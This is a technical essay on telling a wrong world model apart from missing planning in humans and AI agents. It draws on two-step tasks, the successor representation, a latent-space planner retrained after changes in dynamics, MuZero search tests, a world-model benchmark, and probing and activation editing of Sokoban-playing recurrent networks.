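The planning pattern can be misleading too. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated the original task and a simplified one designed to favor planning more. In the original, a planner won on 55.7 percent of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8 percent, so planning had no advantage. The simplified task has common transitions 80 percent of the time and only one option in each second state. The reward probability is 0.8 in one of these states and 0.2 in the other, and the probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this task, the planner won on 64.9 percent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 percent.

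In the simplified task, even the ordinary model-free learner showed the planning pattern. If it already strongly prefers A, A is probably the right choice. Right choices lead more often to wins after common transitions and to losses after rare ones. After these two kinds of trial, the learner is therefore already likely to choose A again, whatever it learns from the outcome. Akam and colleagues removed this false sign of planning by controlling for whether the previous choice had been correct. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, also found that small changes in design can make model-free agents produce the planning pattern.

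This correction doesn't help with an agent that uses the last outcome as a cue. Such an agent learns four fixed responses:

- after a win in $a$, choose A
- after a win in $b$, choose B
- after no win in $a$, choose B
- after no win in $b$, choose A

The agent never predicts where A or B will lead, but if it has just chosen A, these responses match the planner's column in the table exactly. They also work fairly well. Between swaps, the last outcome indicates the better state 80 percent of the time, so the agent wins on about $0.8 \times 0.68 + 0.2 \times 0.32 = 0.61$ of trials.

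This agent can be told apart from a planner because only the most recent trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's values build up over many trials. A more sophisticated agent keeps a running estimate of which second state currently pays better and has a fixed response for each possibility. Its choices look much like a planner's, even in an analysis that includes the effects of several earlier trials, and it wins about as often. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting both algorithms to the data, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, while a person usually does about 200 trials.

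They doubt that such strategies explain most results from people, who have little practice and know the structure of the task from the instructions. The risk is greater for animals, which train for much longer. One remedy is to swap the common and rare transitions occasionally, as in the task in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021). A win in $a$ then no longer indicates which choice to make next, because A may have stopped being the usual route to $a$. A planner can adapt if it keeps its model of the transitions up to date.

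### Stored predictions of future states

Between a stored policy and a full planner lies the successor representation, a table of how often an agent expects to visit each state in the future. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) defines it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$M_\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s \,\right]$$

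The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 whenever the agent is in $s'$ and 0 otherwise, so each entry is a discounted count of visits. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each count by the average reward $r_\pi(s')$ it expects in that state and adds up the results:

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M_\pi(s,s')\, r_\pi(s')$$

The agent can use a new reward immediately, but the counts already combine many transitions and don't automatically update when one of those transitions changes.

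Momennejad and colleagues tested for this difference in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). In their first experiment, participants learned two chains of states, $1 \to 3 \to 5$ and $2 \to 4 \to 6$, with each state shown as a picture. Suppose state 5 gives a reward of 10 and state 6 gives a reward of 1, with no discounting. State 1 is then worth 10 and state 2 is worth 1. Participants next saw only the later parts of the chains, where either the two rewards had been swapped or state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Both changes make state 2 the better start.

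| Agent | Values of 1 and 2 after rewards swap | Values of 1 and 2 after transitions swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Planner with an updated model | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

The successor representation fails after the second change because its entry for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5. To correct that entry, the agent would have to start from state 1 again, and participants couldn't do this before the final test.

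Each of the 58 people in the analysis played 20 games. Their preferences shifted most in games where the rewards changed, less where the transitions changed, and far less where nothing changed. A pure successor representation predicts no shift after a transition change. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine stored predictions with planning.

There is a simpler explanation, which is that people plan but are slower to correct their model's transitions than its rewards. The second experiment addressed this with 88 people who moved through the rooms of a castle. In one condition only a reward changed, but it made a previously poor room the best destination and so changed the best choice in the room before it. Stored predictions fail here because they assume the old choice, much like the two-step models in the LoCA experiments. People adapted to this change about as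 poorly as to a change in transitions, and less well than to an ordinary change in reward. Slow learning about transitions can't explain that, because no transition had changed. (A planner that saved effort by reusing its old choice in the middle room would make the same mistakes, although the first experiment had no choices to reuse.)

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people on a longer version of the task. Standard planning, model-free learning and mixtures of the two could not explain the participants' behaviour. The researchers think people probably used something like a successor representation that predicts future states as if later choices were random, but a planner that learns rewards faster than transitions is also a possible explanation. In the researchers' simulations, agents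 with an ordinary successor representation showed the expected difference only when they discounted future rewards heavily. With weak discounting, the agents failed after every kind of change, so their choices did not reveal the predictions they had stored.

### What carries over to artificial agents

Researchers can make the same mistake with people. If they compare a person with a planner that has a perfect model, they may attribute the effects of a wrong model to habit. They don't know how much the person plans or what model the person uses, and a single planning weight can't separate the two. MuZero's code shows that it searches, so a low weight for MuZero would be evidence about its model or policy prior rather than a lack of planning.

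Akam and colleagues trust most of the human results because a couple of hundred trials leave people little time to learn a fixed response to every recurring situation. That reason doesn't apply to artificial agents, which often train for millions of steps. When a network whose code contains no search passes a test it was trained on extensively, this is weaker evidence of planning than when a person passes after just reading the instructions.

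People already know that wind can blow a carpet off course, and one sentence of instructions can correct their model before the first trial. MuZero has no input for instructions and would have to learn about the wind from its effects. Its errors come from its loss and its recordings rather than from misread instructions, so how often people misunderstand the two-step task is weak evidence of how often MuZero fails a test because of its model.

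## Evidence that can tell a wrong model from missing planning

To find out whether an artificial agent fails because its model is wrong or because it doesn't plan, researchers can retrain only the model, replace it with the real rules, shorten the search, or edit the network's activations during a decision. They can't do these things with a person. Each method can distinguish the two causes in some agents, but each can also mislead.

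| Test | What it needs | What researchers have done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only the model | A model separate from the rest of the agent | Run after changes in dynamics, but not on MuZero |
| Search with the true simulator | A simulator and a search that can use it | Run on MuZero under its usual dynamics and on AlphaZero in changed mazes |
| Compare actions with the agent's own predictions | Predictions for several actions in one situation | Illustrated with a few examples |
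| Pair changes that keep every value with changes that don't | An agent that keeps learning, and full control of the environment | Only a proposal |
| Vary the search | A search of adjustable size | Run on MuZero in new mazes, but not after a change in dynamics |
| Look for plans inside the network | Access to the activations | Run on Sokoban networks under their usual rules |

### Correcting only the model

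The clearest test of this kind comes from *JEPA-TTT* (October 2026), which studies a planner that works from camera images. An encoder turns each image into a latent state, a predictor estimates how a block of five actions will change that state, and a reward head estimates how close a latent state is to completing the task. To choose an action, the program draws 256 random sequences of five blocks and scores each one by

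$$\hat J = \sum_{h=1}^{5} 0.99^h\, R(\hat z_h)$$

Here $\hat z_h$ is the latent state predicted after $h$ blocks and $R$ is the reward head. In each of six rounds, the program keeps the 32 best sequences and draws new ones that resemble them. It then carries out the first block of the best sequence and plans again.

After training, the researchers changed the dynamics in eight ways, two in each of four simulated tasks. In PushT, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, one change rotated every commanded movement by 90 degrees, and the other rotated the block's movement by 90 degrees whenever the disc pushed it. In a task with a robot arm, one change made commands arrive a step late and along the wrong axes. The images and the goals stayed the same. For 500 episodes, the program kept training its predictor on what it observed, without seeing any rewards, while the encoder and the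 reward head stayed frozen.

The table gives scores from 0 to 1. For comparison, the researchers also used PPO, a standard method, to retrain a policy network that has no model, and gave it the true rewards during its 500 episodes. The last two score columns show the best of ten evaluations during those episodes.

| Task and change | Before the change | Old predictor | Retrained policy | Updated predictor | Drop in prediction error |
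|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, commands turned | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 89% |
| PushT, pushes turned | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 45% |
| Two rooms, wave pattern | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 89% |
| Two rooms, grid pattern | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 99% |
| Two-part arm, first change | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Two-part arm, second change | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 82% |
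| Robot arm, mixed axes | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 88% |
| Robot arm, late commands | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 95% |
| Mean | 0.679 | 0.267 | 0.307 | 0.678 | 83% |

The program chose its actions by the same procedure throughout, and the predictor can affect an action only through the predicted states in $\hat J$. If the actions had come from a stored policy, correcting the predictor would not have changed them, and the score would have stayed at 0.267. So the program was already planning when it failed, but badly, because its predicted states were wrong. We can confirm from its code that it plans, which makes the experiment a good check on the method.

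Scores alone would have suggested the opposite, because the planner with its old predictor did slightly worse on average than the policy network without a model.

More training alone doesn't explain the recovery. When the researchers trained the predictor for 500 more episodes without changing the dynamics, the average score rose only from 0.679 to 0.691. But the PushT score rose from 0.27 to 0.36 in that control, so some of its improvement after the changes probably came from more relevant training data. Reporting the best of ten evaluations also overstates performance, and the average over the whole 500 episodes was lower, at 0.571.

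The correction was also slow. In a separate comparison, a version that kept its learning between episodes reached 0.729, while one that discarded it after each episode reached only 0.289. An experimenter who allowed a single episode of learning would have seen almost no recovery and might have concluded that the program could not plan.

MuZero would be harder to correct than the predictor in *JEPA-TTT*, which learned to predict latent states rather than values. Every new image gives that predictor a target, with or without a reward. The *JEPA-TTT* program also has no policy prior or value function that could become outdated. MuZero's value targets come partly from its own searches, which rely on value estimates learned under the old dynamics. Updating only MuZero's dynamics function could therefore train it to reproduce the old values in the new environment. Adding a consistency loss would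 give the dynamics function better targets, but the value function would still need updating.

The test can mislead when the model shares a network with the part that chooses actions, because retraining that network may improve behaviour for reasons unrelated to planning. Anand and colleagues' Q-learning agent, for example, improved when it learned a model that it never planned with. Retraining only the predictor, with everything else frozen, rules this out.

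### Searching with the true simulator

Researchers can also replace the learned model with a simulator of the new dynamics during search. MuZero computes its value estimates and policy prior from latent states, so the program would have to encode each simulated observation first. If a MuZero agent trained before the change failed with its own model but did well with the simulator, its search would be working and its model would be the cause of the failure.

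He et al. made this swap under unchanged dynamics and found that the learned model was limiting the search. Diagnosing a failed dynamics-change test would require repeating the swap after the change, which nobody appears to have done with MuZero.

If the agent also fails with the simulator, we still can't tell whether it is planning, because outdated value estimates can mislead a search even when its model is correct, as in Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes.

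The swap can also lead researchers to overestimate an agent's planning. If they attach a search algorithm and a simulator to a policy network that never had either, the combination plans, but this shows nothing about how the network chose its actions before. The test therefore makes sense only for agents that already search.

### Checking actions against the agent's own predictions

A planner should choose actions that look good according to its own model, even if the model is wrong. Let $\hat Q(s,b)$ be the return that the model predicts for action $b$ in state $s$, and let $Q(s,b)$ be the true return. If the agent takes action $a$, two gaps describe its choice:

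$$\hat g = \max_b \hat Q(s,b) - \hat Q(s,a), \qquad g = \max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)$$

$\hat g$ is the loss according to the model, and $g$ is the real loss. When the planner with the mixed-up bridges takes the route that has become worthless, $\hat g$ is 0 and $g$ is 5.4. A large real loss with no loss according to the model is expected from good planning with a wrong model.

*JEPA-TTT* includes a small version of this comparison, with one pair of plans for each of the four tasks. Both plans in a pair start from the same state, but the program chose one with its old predictor and the other with its updated predictor. The old predictor scored the first plan higher, although the second did better in the real environment. The updated predictor ranked them correctly. Four selected examples can't show how often the old plans failed for this reason, but the same comparison would be easy to make at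 every decision.

However, a stored policy can also pass this check. An agent could learn a policy and a model from the same recordings and never use the model. Both would favour $a$ under the old dynamics, so $\hat g$ would be 0 after the change, just as for the planner. The check is informative only where the model and the stored policy favour different actions. Experimenters can create such cases by letting the agent correct one part of its model, away from the decision they want to test.

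For MuZero, a positive $\hat g$ also needs careful interpretation. The agent may act against its own model's predictions only because a strong prior kept the search too narrow.

### Asking about the environment directly

Some agents don't have a model that researchers can query action by action. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose WorldTest, which tests knowledge of an environment through separate tasks. The agent first explores without reward and may restart the environment at any time. It then has to pursue a definite goal in a modified version of the environment.

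Their benchmark has 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks in each:

- Filling in a hidden part of the final picture of a sequence, by choosing from six options.
- Noticing when one of the rules changes, and reporting the earliest step at which the change shows.
- Reaching a given arrangement of the grid.

The benchmark could help distinguish a wrong model from missing planning if researchers compared an agent's predictions with its actions. If an agent correctly predicts the effects of a new rule but acts as if the old rule held, it has the right model but either isn't using it or is letting old value estimates override it. An agent has a wrong model if it predicts incorrectly and chooses the best action according to those predictions. The benchmark wasn't designed for this comparison, since its prediction and planning tasks don't concern the same decisions.

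Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and several language models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the five models in the main comparison, at 27.5 percent. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which newer Anthropic models have since surpassed. It scored 39.9 percent overall: 55.8 percent on reaching arrangements, 44.2 percent on hidden pictures and 19.8 percent on noticing changes.

The human score of 90.2 percent overstates how well people typically did. For each problem, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, so a problem that people either solve or fail counts as solved if about a quarter of them succeed. The models had one attempt each.

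The models' written reasoning is more useful here than their scores. In the hidden-picture tasks, the models sometimes noted that what they saw contradicted the rules they had learned, but still answered using the old rules. This is a failure to update their model of the task, which a score would not distinguish from a failure to plan.

Reaching an arrangement is weak evidence of planning, because an agent that acted at random did so 40 percent of the time within 1,000 steps. The random agent always succeeded in nine of the worlds.

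Another baseline also shows that a correct model isn't enough. It had the true rules of every world and searched for a route to the goal by trying actions in order, up to a depth and breadth of ten, but it still did worse than people on all three kinds of task. Some of the worlds are random, and some goals need longer plans than this search can find.

### Changes that leave every value intact

In another test, experimenters could create an error in the planner's model themselves, so that they know where it is. In the example with two bridges, the model was wrong about which bridge an action leads to, and only someone who knew this could pick the change that would expose the error.

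Suppose that, in the same environment, the agent's model starts out correct. Action $a$ leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and is worth 9, action $b$ is worth 5.4, and both $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to exits with a reward of 10. The experimenters first reroute $a$ to $s_2$. This changes the dynamics but not the value of any policy, so all agents should keep taking $a$. If an agent's behaviour changes, the novelty itself must be disturbing it, and the experimenters should expect the same disturbance in their other tests.

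The agent then takes $a$ several times. A planner that learns to predict states corrects its prediction. A planner that learns only from rewards, values and good moves still predicts $s_1$ after $a$, because $s_2$ has the same value and best move as $s_1$ and so gives it no error to correct.

Now the experimenters make one of the two exits worthless. They start the agent a few times in the state before that exit so it can learn about the change there, then put it back in $s_0$. The table shows which action each agent should take and what it earns.

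| Change after the rerouting | Planner that predicts states | Planner that predicts only values | Stored policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a$, 9 | $a$, 9 | $a$, 9 |
| $s_2$ now pays 0 | $b$, 5.4 | $a$, 0 | $a$, 0 |
| $s_1$ now pays 0 | $a$, 9 | $b$, 5.4 | $a$, 9 |

After each change, the two planners choose differently from each other and the stored policy agrees with one of them, so experimenters need both changes to tell all three agents apart. The informative mistake is again a planner's switch to $b$ when $s_1$ stops giving reward.

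This test is only a proposal, and it might not work on a real network. MuZero's loss doesn't require the network to distinguish two states with the same value and the same best move, so it might give $s_1$ and $s_2$ nearly the same latent state. If the agent then learned that either exit had become worthless, the predicted value of $a$ could fall, and the agent would switch in both cases. That result would be ambiguous, because a network that doesn't plan could also generalize from one state to the other.

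### More search, less search or none

If an agent's search influences its actions, varying the amount of search should change what it does. In a familiar environment the effect is often small, because the policy prior already favors the best action. Comparing different amounts of search is most informative after the dynamics change, because the prior is then out of date.

An improvement with more search suggests that the model is at least partly right about the new dynamics. Worse performance with more search is also evidence of planning, because a stored policy has no search and cannot get worse in this way. A larger search finds actions that look better according to the model and the value estimates, but if these are wrong, the actions can be worse in reality. Hamrick and colleagues saw this with MuZero in new mazes, and *VPFlow* reports it on some datasets.

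If the amount of search makes no difference after the change, it could be that the prior is too strong for the search to try anything else, or that the model still rates the old action highest. In the second case, the agent compares the alternatives every time but reaches the same wrong answer. Removing the prior would help distinguish these cases, but experiments by He and colleagues suggest that it would also lead the search to actions for which the model is less accurate.

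Experimenters should also have the program always take the most visited action. Otherwise, changing the number of simulations also changes how random the program's choices are, because it changes how evenly the visits are spread.

### Plans inside a network with no built-in search

Many networks have no separate model to correct and no search to switch off. If such a network plans, it must do so in its ordinary layers, so researchers have to look for the planning there. The best-studied case is a network called DRC, trained to play Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Boxes can only be pushed, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. It learned by trial and error, without a model or a search in its code.

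In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. This fits the definition used here, which doesn't require the model to be a separate part of the program.

The researchers looked for plans with linear probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly solve a level by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the picture of the level instead of the activations.

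Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of what the network will do. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the network first marked a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the maps predicted its later moves more accurately.

A probe might find information that the network doesn't use, so they also edited the activations. They built levels with a long route and a short one that the network normally takes. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, with random patterns of similar size for comparison.

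| Layer edited | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The maps therefore affect what the network does. The random patterns also worked about 30 percent of the time in most cases, probably because disturbing the short route was sometimes enough.

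Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network and tested it on hard standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe for box movements predicted over 90 percent of them 50 steps in advance, and using it to edit the activations changed the box's direction as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. The probe for the player's movements was also fairly accurate, scoring 72 out of 100 against 86 for the boxes, but editing with it worked only 7.1 percent of the time. So a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the network uses the information the probe finds.

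Extra time helped this network as extra search helps a planner. Standing still for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, mainly because it stopped making hasty pushes that ruined the level. The network had also learned to gain time by walking in circles before difficult pushes. When the researchers gave it six free steps, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared.

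But planning, as defined here, requires comparing alternatives as well as having a plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such comparisons and found little sign of them. They couldn't find any estimate of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

A year later, the same group found a mechanism that does choose between routes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified 59 "path channels" in their network, which are layers of the grid that store routes directly. High activity on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Wiping the memory of the path channels at each step lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while wiping the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent.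 Wiping only 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the size of the second group, still lowered the rate by 41.3 percent.

The connections between these channels contain part of a model. They extend a route by one square in the direction a push would move the box. Walls produce negative activity that stops the route and can also travel back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another. When two routes lead from the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression.

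So the network predicts where boxes would go along different routes and settles on one, which seems enough to count as planning. Its comparison is crude, though. The activity in the channels does not reflect how long a route is, and shorter routes usually win because they connect box and target first. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other trained networks. (One researcher worked on all three papers, so they are not fully independent, but Bush and colleagues trained their own network and used different methods.)

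None of these experiments changed how boxes move. Bush and colleagues come closest, with a few examples in which walls appear or disappear during a level and the network revises its plan. Walls still block movement in these levels, so the network can apply what it has already learned.

A stricter test would make pushed boxes slide until they hit something. The connections would presumably still extend each route by one square per push, so the path channels would contain routes that sliding boxes can't follow. If the network failed while its channels contained complete routes from boxes to targets that would work if boxes didn't slide, its model would be at fault. If it failed and the channels contained no such routes, that would suggest missing planning, although the network might hold its plans in a form that the researchers had not learned to read.
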